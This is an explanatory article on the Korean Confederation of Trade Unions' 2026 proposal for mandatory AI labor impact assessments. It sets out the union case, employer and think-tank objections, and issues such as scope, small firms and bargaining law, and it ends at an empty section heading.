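# The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions' proposal for mandatory AI labor impact assessments

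## The meeting of 10 April 2026 and what was proposed

On 10 April 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae-myung met the leaders of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU) at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul. The KCTU is one of the country's two national union federations and has more than a million members. Its leaders asked the government to require a labor impact assessment before artificial intelligence (AI) is adopted. Such an assessment studies in advance how a technology is likely to affect jobs, pay, working conditions and workers' rights. Lee told them there was no need for "excessive fear" over AI job losses and urged a measured policy response with input from labor, according to GDELT Cloud's *South Korea's Lee says no "excessive fear" over AI job losses* (2026), an entry in a database of news events.

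Only the outline of the request is on record. The government would require an assessment before the technology is introduced. The GDELT Cloud entry draws on a single article and covers Lee's words but not the assessments. The Financial News' *President Lee* (2026) quotes Lee's opening remarks at length, but they do not mention AI. It is also unclear whether Lee's remark about fear was a reply to the proposal or a general comment. The KCTU's other statements that winter and spring give some idea of what its leaders had in mind, but they were not part of the request.

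### The two federations and the council

Unions that had grown up outside the officially recognized labor movement formed the KCTU in 1995. Its chair is Yang Kyung-soo. The other national federation is the older Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU), led by Kim Dong-myung. The most important difference between them for AI policy is where they negotiate. The FKTU takes part in the Economic, Social and Labor Council, a presidential body in which unions, employers and the government negotiate policy, a process Koreans call social dialogue. The KCTU left the council's forerunner in 1999 and has not taken part since.

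The quarrel goes back to the Asian financial crisis. In February 1998 the KCTU's leaders signed a pact in the forum's forerunner, the Tripartite Commission, that cleared the way for employers to dismiss workers for business reasons and to use agency labor. The federation's delegates voted the pact down within days, and the leadership resigned. A year later, with restructuring and layoffs still going on, the KCTU left the commission. The federation has strongly suspected ever since that the forum exists to get labor to sign off on concessions. In 2020 delegates rejected another tripartite agreement, this time on the pandemic, and the KCTU chair who had negotiated it resigned.

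Lee has tried to bring the federation back. Both union chairs had lunch with him on 4 September 2025 and said they would join in social dialogue, as Asia Business Daily's *"Participation in Social Dialogue"...Major Labor Unions Hold First Luncheon with President Lee* reported. For the KCTU, that meant talks under the National Assembly, separate from the presidential council. On 13 November Lee was still appealing to labor and management not to refuse dialogue, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung Presides Over Senior Secretary Meeting on the 13th*, which also noted the KCTU's refusal since 1999. People on the labor left were still arguing over participation in October 2026. The activist Hong Myung-kyo (2026), in *민주노총, '사회적 대화 참여'가 아니라 '전략 없음'이 문제다!*, argued that the KCTU's problem was its lack of strategy, whether or not it joined the talks.

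Because the KCTU stays outside the council, it has no seat on the council's new committee on AI, the subject it wanted to raise. On 19 March 2026, three weeks before the meeting at Cheong Wa Dae, the council held its first plenary session under Lee and set up seven committees, including one on "labor-management coexistence in the AI transition". The Korea Times reported that this committee's task is to map how AI spreads through workplaces, how jobs and skills will change, and how labor and management might cooperate over it. This differs from a labor impact assessment because the committee surveys the economy as a whole and does not require anyone to study a particular system before it goes into a workplace.

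### From Hyundai's robots to the February talks

The dispute that put AI and jobs on the front pages began in January 2026, when Hyundai Motor announced its plans for Atlas, a humanoid robot developed by its American affiliate Boston Dynamics. Hyundai said it would mass-produce Atlas at its new plant in the United States by 2028 and then gradually deploy it across its assembly lines. Hyundai's union, which belongs to the KCTU through the Korean Metal Workers' Union, strongly opposed the plan.

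At a meeting with senior aides on 29 January, Lee said that a union appeared to have announced it would keep robots out of production sites, and that this might be "part of its overall protest strategy". The Korea Times' *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era* (2026) interpreted this as a message to the Hyundai union. Lee compared AI to a massive wagon (also translated as a "great cart") that nobody can avoid, mentioned the workers who broke machines in an earlier industrial age, and told workers to adapt quickly. Park Sang-man, the head of the metalworkers' union, was still disputing the wagon comparison in an interview with The Korea Times (2026) ten days after the April meeting.

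The next day Lee returned to the subject before an audience of young entrepreneurs. *Lee pledges to expand support for starting new biz amid AI transition* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he cited Atlas and the worry it had caused in the job market, and promised more state support for people who start businesses. Lee's remedy accepts that the robots will arrive and helps individuals find other work, whereas an assessment before adoption would add a step for employers to complete before bringing robots into the factory.

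Yang gave the unions' answer at a press conference on 5 February, saying that AI brought in without a labor-management agreement would "rapidly destroy jobs and create a new underclass living in extreme poverty". The Korea Times (2026) reported this as organized labor's standing position, and Yang applied it to industrial robots and automation generally. Yang was demanding agreement, which goes much further than a study.

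The tone changed six days later, on 11 February, when the labor ministry and the KCTU launched a consultative body that was to meet every month, with parallel bodies for the FKTU and for employers. Vice labor minister Kwon Chang-jun called it the first structured channel for regular policy talks between the government and the KCTU. He said the ministry would use it to hear from workers on the ground and would reflect what they said in policy on AI and industrial change. This was a real opening for a federation that had been outside the council for 27 years, though the body included only the KCTU and one ministry, without employers.

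At the launch, the KCTU's representative said that industrial restructuring and AI were reshaping both employment and the organization of work, and that the government should accept "institutional responsibilities that go beyond the level of individual enterprises" (The Korea Times, 2026). Of the federation's known statements before April, this is the closest to the proposal. A union as strong as Hyundai's can fight over robots plant by plant, but most Korean workers have no union, and a duty the government placed on every adopter of AI would cover them too. The request for compulsory assessments plausibly grew out of this thinking, though no KCTU statement on record makes the connection.

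### The other business of the meeting

AI was a small part of the 10 April meeting. Judging by The Financial News, Lee devoted the opening remarks mainly to fixed-term contracts. Korea's Act on the Protection of Fixed-Term and Part-Time Employees is meant to turn a job that lasts more than two years into a regular one. Lee complained that employers avoid this by hiring someone for one year and eleven months, letting the worker go for a short break, and then signing another contract of the same length, even where they could use the same person for five or ten years. Lee said that a rule meant to protect workers had in practice become a ban on employing anyone beyond two years, and that it forced people out of work.

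Lee drew the broader conclusion that efforts to strengthen workers' status had ended up weakening it. He said that non-regular workers do the same work as regular employees for much less pay, that the shorter the contract, the lower the pay, and that employers had begun to avoid regular hires altogether by using short contracts, in-house subcontracting and agency labor. Lee did not apply this argument to the AI proposal, but anyone who believes that employers work around protective rules will ask how they would work around a compulsory assessment.

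Lee proposed a negotiated solution. He said the government should lead the talks, and each side should explain its situation and receive gains that match its concessions. He asked the KCTU to participate more actively in social dialogue and help find a realistic alternative to the two-year limit. He also argued that small business owners, suppliers and franchisees should have the right to organize and bargain collectively, which competition law now forbids and punishes.

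AI may have had more time after the opening remarks, but other meetings between Lee and the federations followed the same pattern. At the lunch of September 2025, the union leaders raised the gap between secure and insecure jobs, a later retirement age and a working week of four and a half days. Lee received the FKTU's leaders separately on 24 March 2026. The theme was new growth together with labor, and the program went through labor policy sector by sector, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung Holds Blue House Meeting* (2026). Lee spoke there of workers as the weaker party and of the need to guarantee their rights to organize, bargain and strike, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). When he had tea with both chairs on 3 September 2026, the retirement age made the headline in The Financial News' *President Lee Jae Myung Meets Leaders of Two Major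 Labor Federations* (2026).

### What the request leaves open

A requirement to assess the effects of AI on labor could mean a form that a personnel department fills in or something close to a permit system. The terms that would show which of these the KCTU was asking for are not on record.

The employer, a public agency, an outside body, or management and union together could do the assessing. Korea has a procedure with a very similar name, the employment impact assessment, in which the state studies how public policies affect employment. It does not apply to a company's decision to buy robots, and it is not what the KCTU proposed. Its history does show how easily assessments can happen late. Lee Jun-hee (2026), in *고용영향평가 사전평가 10% 그쳐*, reported on a study for the labor ministry which found that about eight in ten of these assessments took place while a project was running or after it had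 ended. The share of advance assessments had fallen to around 10 percent over the past five years.

The scope of the duty is just as unclear. Yang's February remarks were about robots and automation, which suggests factories. Three weeks before the meeting, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington technology policy institute that opposes the KCTU's position, wrote that the federation wanted stronger safeguards on AI in workplace decisions. It also wrote that labor leaders wanted clearer rules for systems that affect hiring, evaluation or working conditions, which would include office software. An opponent's paraphrase is weak evidence for the details, but it is consistent with Yang's remarks if the KCTU meant to cover both factory automation and office software. Nothing indicates whether small firms would be exempt, or whether a trial, a purchase or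 an update to a program already in use would count as adoption.

At a logistics center attached to one of the country's biggest car plants, The Korea Times found a robot that follows a digital map to fetch parts that a worker used to haul. Nobody had negotiated the change. A rule written for humanoid robots such as Atlas might not cover this simpler machine, but a rule broad enough to include it would also apply to a very large number of ordinary purchases.

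When an assessment predicts harm, the weakest arrangement would require only that it be published. A stronger one would add consultation, in which the employer must inform workers and hear their views but keeps the decision. Under co-determination, which is stronger still, certain decisions need the consent of workers' representatives or an arbitrator's ruling. Yang's call for a labor-management agreement points toward co-determination, and the KCTU could naturally see the assessment as a step toward it. The request recorded on 10 April does not go that far, so opponents and supporters who treat it as a union veto over technology overstate it.

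Korean unions cannot currently force talks on whether to adopt AI. Kim Sang-yu (2026), in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나*, explains that under labor ministry guidance of September 2026, employers do not have to bargain over the decision itself, although they can be required to bargain over its consequences. A mandatory assessment at the time of the decision would therefore give workers information at a stage where they have no right to negotiate. Its value to them would depend on whether anyone had to act on it.

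There is no information about penalties. "Compulsory" implies some consequence for an employer that skips the study, but a law that imposed a small fine would be quite different from one that ordered the employer to switch the system off.

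## The union case for compulsory assessment

At the press conference of 5 February 2026, two months before the KCTU's leaders met Lee, Yang Kyung-soo called for labor impact assessment by name. He compared it to an environmental impact assessment, which examines, before work begins, how a project will affect its surroundings. Lee Jun-hee (2026), in *민주노총 "현대차 아틀라스, 무조건 반대는 아니다"*, reports Yang's argument that unless someone weighs the effects on employment and industry together and plans for them, the quality of workers' jobs will fall sharply.

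The comparison suggests a demanding rule. In Korea a developer cannot start building until the environmental procedure is complete, so under the same rule a new AI system would have to wait until its study was done. But Yang's example was a labor policy and its effects on employment, which sounds more like a check on the government's own plans than on an employer buying software. The 10 April request for an assessment before AI is adopted fits the environmental model better.

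### Why before adoption

The union argument, pieced together from statements by Yang and the KCTU's member unions, is that employers decide on AI alone, workers hear about it only afterward, and the losses fall on people who had no part in the decision. Once the money is spent, an employer has little reason to reconsider, so the talks shrink to transfers and severance pay. Requiring an assessment before adoption, the argument goes, would leave time to change the plan, retrain people or bargain over terms.

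Park Sang-man of the Korean Metal Workers' Union gave the fullest version of the union case in April 2026, in an interview for The Korea Times' *Korea's largest industrial union criticizes employers for shutting workers out*. He said that "no AI deployment should happen without workers at the table". Park, who used to work on the shop floor at Hyundai, said the union was not against technology. He said companies had introduced earlier waves of automation through negotiations at each plant, with joint safety measures, but were now skipping that step and calling anyone who complained anti-technology. He opposed robots and AI that management pushed through without serious negotiation. If that went on, he said, people might have to ask whether a Luddite-style movement was exactly what the situation needed.

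Park also wanted robots to go first into dangerous work, such as firefighting or underwater jobs in shipyards, ahead of tasks that employ many people. An employer can act on that preference only before it has chosen what to automate.

The experience of other KCTU unions gives some support to Park's distinction between opposing robots and opposing their unilateral introduction. An Jin-i (2026), in *일자리 로봇 도입, 민주적으로 합시다*, interviewed Han Sun-beom, policy director of the parcel delivery workers' union, about a machine that sorts packages for four or five drivers at a time. Drivers who got the machine before 2020 liked it because they had been doing all the sorting by hand. Its mistakes meant that parcels had to travel back along the belt, but working time fell. The same union is unenthusiastic about an app that would track drivers' heart rates, since a company could use the readings to drop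 someone with high blood pressure. Han would prefer limits on hours and parcel volumes.

Hyundai's union took a harder line in January when it vowed to let in "not a single robot" without its agreement. This is formally a condition rather than a refusal, but it amounts to a veto if the union can withhold agreement indefinitely.

GM Korea, the American carmaker's local subsidiary, illustrates Park's complaint. In 2025, management introduced an AI agent called Glean for office staff on directives from its US headquarters. A year later, the union was still trying to get a say over it in the annual wage talks (Kwon, 2026, *GM Korea union puts brakes on AI adoption, raising productivity concerns*). The union warned that using the tool to evaluate workers or gather information on them could violate their rights. The company answered that staff used Glean for support tasks such as searching internal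 files, and that it had no plans to replace production workers with AI.

By November the office workers' branch at GM Korea was complaining that managers were checking how much each employee used Glean. Oh Min-kyu, research director of the labor institute Haebang, discussed the complaint in a column, *"우리 목소리 들어달라"는 AI 도입 기업들, 노동자 목소리부터 들어라* (2026). Oh infers that the only plausible purpose is personnel evaluation, and objects that there was no bargaining or consultation beforehand. Nobody at GM Korea is known to have lost a job to Glean, so an assessment that counted only jobs would have missed the dispute.

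### Who bears the losses

Some of the workers most exposed to these decisions don't work for the company that makes them. In Hyundai's demonstration, the Atlas robot pulled parts from a rack and packed them into kits for the assembly line, work that Park said subcontractors' employees do today. Oh reports that GM has begun grading its suppliers' factories on automation, from one point for manual work to five for plants that run on AI and data. According to Kwon, GM is expected to use these grades in evaluating Korean suppliers, starting with its next vehicle model. Suppliers' workers could then lose their jobs because of a standard set in Detroit, and an assessment that covered only GM Korea's own employees would leave them out.

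The Yellow Envelope Act, amendments in force since March 2026, was supposed to let such workers bargain with the company at the top of the chain. Yang said in June that fewer than ten of roughly 500 workplaces had begun talks. *KCTU Chief Gives Lee Jae-myung Administration '70 out of 100'* (Jeong, 2026) reports a lower KCTU count, in which unions had approached 485 companies but only one, a hospital in Incheon, was negotiating.

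The unions also argue that employers miscalculate the effects of new technology when they assess them alone. Lee Seung-ho, safety director of the railway workers' union, told An about a machine that replaces railway sleepers. Managers estimated what share of a crew's work the machine would take over and cut the crew from eight people to seven. But the crew's day also includes safety training, collecting materials and travelling to the site, and Lee Seung-ho estimated that the machine saved less than a sixteenth of the crew's time. On those figures, the remaining seven had to do the work of more than seven and a half people, an increase of over 7 percent each. This is only one union officer's account, but the crew could have quickly caught the mistake he describes.

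Even a government survey of AI's effects on society and jobs includes no workers, according to Choi Hyo-kyung's (2026) report on a parliamentary audit, *AI가 일자리에 미칠 영향 조사한다면서⋯노동자는 뺐다*. The National Information Society Agency is surveying executives and personnel managers at 500 companies, and only one of the seven experts who reviewed the questions specialized in employment. The agency and the science ministry promised to set up discussions that include labor. This matters to the KCTU because a compulsory assessment answered only by employers would have the same defect.

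### What a union could do with an assessment

Korean unions have a practical reason to want AI's predicted effects in writing. Employers must bargain over the consequences of AI only once a change in working conditions is "objectively expected". Under the labor ministry's guidance, as the lawyer Kim Sang-yu explains it, a mere possibility that jobs will change or disappear is not enough. The duty can arise when a company confirms or announces a staffing plan that it has settled or is still drawing up, or when it publishes plans for transfers as part of a restructuring. If AI on a production line turns three shifts into two, for example, the union can demand talks about the shifts and the transfers.

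The union struggles to prove that a change is expected, because the employer holds the staffing plan and chooses when to announce it. If a compulsory assessment predicted the loss of a shift, the union would have a document, written before the system was running, to cite as grounds for bargaining. An assessment carries no sanction of its own, but this use would give it practical force. That is the best reason for a union to want one, even if it regards the study itself as paperwork. Nobody has tested whether a labor commission would accept such a document as evidence that a change is objectively expected.

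Employers can follow this reasoning too, and it gives them a motive to write vague assessments. A union can't use a prediction of "possible changes in some duties". Kim already advises companies to involve personnel and legal staff early, to check how jobs, workload and hours will change, and to keep the decision to adopt AI separate from its effects on working conditions. A company that takes this advice will already have most of an assessment on file. If assessments became compulsory, its workers would mainly gain the right to read them, provided the law gave them that right.

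The Metal Workers' Union wants to avoid vague studies by having companies and unions carry them out jointly. It is drafting model clauses for collective agreements that would require a company to notify the union in advance and work with it to assess the effects on jobs and working conditions. The company would also have to disclose the data and algorithms behind any personnel decisions that use AI, and could not monitor workers secretly or let AI fully replace human judgment. The GM Korea union's demands in June grew out of this program. The clauses are the most detailed design to come from inside the KCTU, but they would bind only companies that sign them, and there is no record of the KCTU putting them to Lee.

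A long dispute over cameras in train cabs illustrates what talks before installation can achieve. Plans to film drivers surfaced around 2013, and the drivers objected to them as surveillance. The cameras' direction mattered because many cabs have no toilet, so drivers bring a container to use instead. The union collected 50,000 signatures against the plan in 2025 and recently agreed to cameras that show as little of the driver's body as possible. The drivers got a better design, but it took more than a decade, and employers associate "consent" with this kind of delay.

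### Agreement and a share of the gains

On 5 February Yang called agreement with the union over workplace changes "common sense" and said he did not want to block AI. He said robots and automation should go ahead only after enough deliberation and agreement on their effects on labor and the alternatives that would be in place, according to People Matters' *South Korea pushes AI job protection bill following Hyundai's humanoid robot plans* (2026). An assessment would supply the facts for that deliberation, and agreement would have to follow. Park goes further and wants the law to recognize a union's right to veto or consent to key AI deployments.

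Yang's language was milder by June. To mark Lee's first year in office, he gave the government's labor policy 70 points out of 100, ten fewer than after its first hundred days. Kim Nam-hee (2026), in *The Lee Jae Myung administration has only an AI growth strategy*, reports his complaint that a boom in chips and share prices had done nothing for workers, whose real wages had been flat for five years. Yang called AI an irresistible trend and said that workers must be consulted before it is introduced. He wanted these discussions in each workplace, in each industry and across society, as Herald Business' *A Kospi of 8,000 is not a happiness index for workers* (2026) also reported.

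Consultation is a much weaker demand than agreement. The change of word supports only limited conclusions, because Kim Nam-hee's article is a machine translation and Yang was answering questions on many subjects. But a demand for consultation fits better with a compulsory study than a demand for a veto does, and it would be politically easier for the government to grant.

The KCTU also wants workers and the public to share in the wealth AI produces. In a televised debate on 24 February, Yang said that the skills of Korean car workers were a great asset for training robots, and that the public had produced the material from which other AI systems learn. He argued that society should therefore recognize that workers and citizens have a claim on the resulting wealth, though perhaps not ownership of the robots, and that the government could use the proceeds as seed money for good jobs. In June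 he extended the argument to the large profits of companies such as Samsung Electronics. The union there had asked for 15 percent of operating profit, and Yang complained that nobody discussed the other 85 percent.

An assessment could help here too if it had to estimate what the employer would save. People Matters cites analysts who put the upkeep of one Atlas robot at about 14 million won a year, against roughly 130 million won for a human worker. The robot's figure leaves out the purchase price, so the true saving is smaller. With an official estimate, a union could at least bargain over a number the company had accepted. Yang has not proposed this use of assessments. He also kept profit sharing out of the demands for the KCTU's general strike in July, which he called to force companies to bargain with their subcontractors' workers.

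### Disagreements on the labor side

Jung Min-ho's *Labor, gov't launch consultative body as concerns rise over AI* (2026) reports that the leaders of the KCTU and the FKTU met on 10 February 2026 and promised to cooperate on AI. They therefore seem to differ more over method than aims. The Economic, Social and Labor Council, in which the FKTU sits, had already held a forum on AI and work in July 2025, where participants stressed cooperation and retraining (Asia Business Daily, *Labor, Management, and Government Must Cooperate to Respond to AI Changes*). The council's AI committee has since begun a year of talks on managing the transition in workplaces (The Korea Times, *Korea launches tripartite committee to tackle AI's impact on labor*, 2026).

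The FKTU's route has a clear advantage because it includes employers, who would find it harder to evade a rule they had helped to write. But the council only advises the president, and companies will keep buying AI systems while it deliberates. The KCTU emphasizes the state's role more. In February it said the government's choices would largely decide whether the transition became a disaster for workers or a chance to improve their lives. A legal duty to assess follows naturally from that view, and it would not require the KCTU to return to the council.

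The sharpest criticism of the KCTU's leadership comes from its left. In October, Hong Myung-kyo criticized Yang for treating workers' skills as property and asking for payment in the television debate. Hong wrote that this means accepting that the robots are coming and haggling over compensation afterward, with workers selling what is needed to build their own replacements. Hong thinks unions have a right to refuse new technology or control how fast and where it is introduced, and that Yang reduced this right to a bargaining chip. In Hong's view, Yang should have demanded limits on collecting data from people at work and a rule requiring workers' consent to algorithms.

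Hong is unfair to Yang on one point. Yang had said publicly nineteen days before the debate that AI needed a labor-management agreement, and the Metal Workers' clauses cover part of what Hong asks for. These earlier statements are the nearest thing to a reply from the KCTU side. However, Yang's June remark about an irresistible trend is close to the attitude Hong attacks. Hong also complains that the leaders are keen to meet Lee but say little of substance when they do. That is hard to judge for the April meeting because so little of it is on record.

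Hong also expects AI to push workers harder more often than it replaces them, with cameras and sensors timing every movement and every break. If Hong is right, assessments would need to measure the pace of work, surveillance and rest, because forecasts of job numbers would miss the more common harm.

Oh Min-kyu makes the related point that workers do the work of getting AI to function. Call center staff adopt, correct or discard the answers a system suggests, and calm the customers it has failed. Delivery riders fix wrong map pins and find entrances missing from the algorithm's data. Oh's earlier column, *美교사연맹과 앤트로픽의 'AI 교섭'이 한국 노동운동에 던지는 질문* (2026), has the subtitle "workers are not beta testers for new technology", based on a line in an agreement that two American teachers' unions signed with the AI company Anthropic. The agreement bars the company from training its models on data from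 students and teachers, and requires a privacy impact assessment before the company adds risky new features. A school can seek damages or end its contract if the company breaks the terms.

Oh admires the American unions for writing the rules themselves and for negotiating over how AI is used rather than whether to use it. In that agreement, an assessment is one clause among many, and the remedies for a breach give it force. Oh also wants employers to include error correction, mental strain and the pressure of being watched in their workplace safety assessments, and to keep investigating these problems with the union. Continued investigation is hard to reconcile with a single study before adoption, because most of the errors that riders and call center staff correct become visible only when the system is in use.

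### Which steps hold up

If people should have a say in decisions that may take away their livelihood, there is good reason to give them early notice. Workers cannot negotiate over a plan they have not heard about, and a plan is easier to change before the contract is signed. The ministry's guidance confirms the unions' claim that employers may make the decision alone. But notice alone would give workers time to bargain, so a compulsory assessment adds something only if it can predict effects well enough to be useful and if employers would otherwise withhold what they know.

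How late workers find out about a new technology depends on what it is. Hyundai widely publicized its robots about two years before it planned to use them, so its union didn't need an assessment to learn of the plan. Employers introduce office software and small transport robots without a public announcement. The unions' argument about timing is strongest for these ordinary systems, but they are also the ones that would make a universal assessment requirement expensive.

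Another problem is that the workers who most need protection could not use an assessment on their own. A strong union can base a bargaining demand on one, but it may be able to win a joint study through its collective agreement without a new law. Workers without a union have nobody to bargain for them, so the law would have to give the assessment some legal force, for example by letting a public agency order changes.

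Labor scholars interviewed in Jung Min-ho's *AI era forces Korea's labor, capital to negotiate new 'survival pact'* (2026) saw no mass layoffs so far. No Se-ri of the state-funded Korea Labor Institute said entry-level openings were slowly closing while total staff numbers held steady. Young people whom a company never hires are not represented when the union and management discuss an assessment. Existing staff might even accept a system if the company cut hiring instead of their jobs. Ahn Jong-ki of Korea University supports new rules on how companies introduce AI, retrain workers and share the gains, but warns that unions that insist on freezing every job in place will lose influence.

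Finally, the argument assumes that an employer who must pause to study a plan's effects will change the plan or negotiate, but the employer could also invest elsewhere. Hyundai's union predicted something like this in January, according to Asia Business Daily, when it said that new factories where robots can be used would take over production while plants in Korea stood idle. The union meant this as an accusation against Hyundai, but an employer could cite the same prediction as a reason not to slow automation in Korea.

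## The case against it from employers and technology policy analysts

The most detailed criticism of the KCTU's approach is ITIF's *KCTU's Digital Policy Push Risks Protecting Yesterday's Jobs*, published on 20 March 2026, three weeks before the federation's leaders met Lee. It responded to the consultative body that the labor ministry and the KCTU had launched in February. The article mentions labor impact assessments only once, as something "some union proposals" emphasize. It criticizes the general direction of KCTU policy and was published before the federation made its request.

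ITIF accepts that labor should help shape digital policy and that Korea needs safeguards where AI evaluates, manages or watches employees, but it objects to "building a de facto permission structure around adoption". A transparency rule lets an employer go ahead after explaining what a system does, while a permission structure makes the employer wait until other people are satisfied, which can amount to a veto even if nobody formally holds one. ITIF prefers the ministry's plan for 2026, which consists of surveys on AI's effects by industry and occupation and an ethics guideline for AI at work.

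A labor impact assessment would act as a permit only if a regulator or a union had to approve it. Yang's call in February for labor-management agreement gave ITIF some reason to expect such a requirement.

ITIF cites official figures to argue that the danger is not pressing. Korea had about 28 million people in work in January 2026, some 108,000 more than a year earlier. The total is weak evidence, since it can grow while AI removes particular jobs. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026), published a month before, acknowledges that Korea has no frequent data on layoffs and job moves like those the United States collects. The figures do weaken the case for hurrying a law through, but a procedure meant to act before jobs are lost doesn't depend on losses having already happened.

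To help workers move between jobs, ITIF instead wants more retraining, better job matching, and temporary income support for people learning new skills, but not a permanent basic income. It points out that only 13 percent of Korean adults take part in learning, compared with an OECD average of 40 percent, and that only 42 percent of firms using AI train their staff to work with it. It also wants regularly published data on layoffs and displacement. These measures are compatible with an assessment, and companies required to forecast which jobs will change would produce some of the information that retraining programs need.

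ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Samsung, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas. The online retailer Coupang is also a donor, and ITIF's March article criticizes the KCTU's involvement in platform regulation. Many of these companies would sell or use the systems that a compulsory assessment would cover. Most of ITIF's figures come from public bodies and anyone can check them. But the March article reports the OECD's finding of little effect on total employment and leaves out a result less favorable to its case, from the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea*, which links older forms of AI to slower growth in permanent jobs for young people and in manufacturing. ITIF's February article did mention pressure on younger workers.

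### What the employers' federations want

Korea's main employer bodies have said much less about assessments. Sohn Kyung-shik, chairman of the Korea Enterprises Federation, represented the country's employers at the International Labour Conference in Geneva on 10 June 2026. *KEF chairman urges cooperative labor relations in AI transformation at ILO* (Nam, 2026) reports that Sohn called it urgent to loosen the strong protection of regular workers and standardized working hours. He also asked for more vocational training and public investment in infrastructure. He urged companies to do all they could to keep jobs secure, and unions to stop making "excessive demands", referring to the bonus claims at Samsung Electronics.

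The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents the big conglomerates, held a seminar on AI and jobs in Seoul on 7 July. Its vice chairman, Kim Chang-beom, said companies still tied to the industrial era's rigid labor market would struggle to lead in the age of AI (Lee Ho-gil, 2026, *한경협 "AI 시대에 맞는 새로운 고용 패러다임 모색해야"*). The seminar's message was that AI reshapes jobs more than it replaces them, and that Korea needs a new employment model because patching the existing rules will not be enough (Seo Young-wook, 2026, *"AI 시대 노동시장 대전환…새 고용 패러다임 필요"*).

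Neither federation is known to have addressed the April proposal directly. It is fairly safe to infer that both oppose it, because they want fewer constraints on how companies use labor and an assessment would add one.

Kim Dong-hee, a team leader at the Korea Enterprises Federation, explained the reasoning behind this position at a National Assembly forum in 2026. Bizhankook's *Industrial Competitiveness Without Employment is a Fiction* quotes Kim as saying that policy should secure employment across the whole labor market instead of stability at a single workplace. On this view, an assessment measures the wrong thing because it counts the jobs a system removes from one company and misses those it helps create elsewhere.

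### Delay and compliance cost

The closest thing to a Korean business reaction to an assessment came in March, when the Metal Workers' Union asked 16 large companies for advance notice of AI and a joint study of its effects. According to Asia Business Daily's *Differences in Determining Employer Status of Primary Contractors*, the demand would "inevitably disrupt" Hyundai's plans for Atlas and the use of welding robots in shipyards. The article does not explain how long a study would take or why disruption would be inevitable. It does report that the unions at Hyundai and Kia wanted an immediate halt to any automation plan that did not guarantee jobs, which would certainly cause delay.

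Any assessment would cost money, even if nobody acted on it, but none of these critics estimates how much. It could also delay adoption, depending on whether the employer must wait for the result and what the employer is buying. Kim Jun-ha, who runs the robot maker Diden Robotics, told the National Assembly forum that a single robot hand costs around 75 million won and a full set of arms and legs more than 300 million. He said replacing workers in general manufacturing was not realistic at those prices. A study of humanoid robots could therefore finish well before the robots arrived. Office software is harder to assess in time, because a company can start using it the day it subscribes and the supplier may change it every few weeks. If every update counted as adoption, employers would never finish assessing it.

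Employers elsewhere have objected to duties much milder than a veto. The Australian Council of Trade Unions proposed agreements that would require employers to consult staff before introducing AI. Ai Group, an employers' association, replied that companies must not be "unreasonably prevented" from deciding how and when to adopt it, according to HRD's *Ai Group critical of union push for AI agreements*. Korean employers would probably say the same of a mandatory assessment that came with consultation.

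Mandatory assessments could also speed up the automation they are meant to slow. Before the Yellow Envelope Act took effect, experts told The Korea Times that companies might rush to install robots while unions still had less power. The article, *'Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (2026), also raises the opposite possibility, that stronger unions would slow robots down. A long gap between passing an assessment law and enforcing it would create the same incentive to rush. In February, ITIF asked for about three years, instead of one, to adjust to the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI. If lawmakers applied that request to an assessment law, the gap would be longer.

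Unions can answer that conflict causes delay too. Hyundai's workers began a partial strike on 15 July, their first over humanoid robots (Yoo, 2026, *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*). An agreed procedure might have cost less than a stopped assembly line. But the union opposed the robots themselves, and a study confirming that they would replace people could just as easily have hardened its position.

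Park Ji-soon, a law professor at Korea University, objects that the Yellow Envelope Act, by allowing disputes over managerial decisions, sets workers' rights to organize, bargain and strike against the constitution's protection of management rights. The same objection would count heavily against an assessment that let a union or an agency stop a purchase. It has much less force against a duty to study the effects, because the employer would still make the decision.

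### Small firms

Unlike a large manufacturer, a workshop with 12 employees has no lawyers or personnel department to write an assessment, so it would have to pay a consultant or fill in a form without much thought. Small Korean firms are also less likely to have guidelines on AI or its use. In a 2024 survey by the Korea Labor Institute, only about a quarter of firms with fewer than 300 employees had them, compared with a third of larger firms. Bang Hyung-jun (2026), a researcher at the institute, included the result in *AIと韓国労働市場の変化*, a presentation to a workshop with Japanese colleagues.

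Bang also uses an OECD survey in which 31 percent of small and medium-sized Korean firms had adopted generative AI, compared with 39 percent across the seven countries surveyed. Roughly half of the firms that did not use it cited legal or regulatory worries, and roughly half said their staff lacked the skills. The legal worries suggest that another legal duty would deter some firms from adopting AI, even if no one could block the purchase of an AI system. The lack of skills supports ITIF's emphasis on training.

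This evidence also narrows ITIF's claim that AI is spreading weakly in Korea. In *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a policy paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, Chang Ji-yeon cites OECD figures showing that 28 percent of Korean firms with ten or more employees use AI, the highest rate in the OECD. The two surveys measure different things, but both can be right if large companies adopt AI quickly and small ones lag. Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Drives Employment Growth in the Service Sector* also reported sharp differences by company size. Weak diffusion is therefore mostly a reason for lighter requirements for small firms.

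Exempting small firms from the assessments would give them one more reason not to grow. ITIF's *Korea's Real Jobs Problem Isn't AI* (2026), written for the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, argues that Korea already has too many rules that depend on firm size. Firms lose subsidies and take on new duties as they grow, so many choose to stay small. Only 13.9 percent of Koreans work in large firms, against an OECD average of 32.2 percent, and workers in firms with five to nine employees earn about 54 percent of what the largest firms pay.

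It would also leave out the workers with the least protection, for whom a law would matter most. ITIF cites official figures showing that unions organize roughly 35 percent of workers in firms with 300 or more employees, but only 0.1 percent in firms with fewer than 30. A rule based on the number of workers a system affects, rather than company size, would avoid the worst of the problem, though it could still miss a chain of small shops using the same software.

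### Competition from abroad

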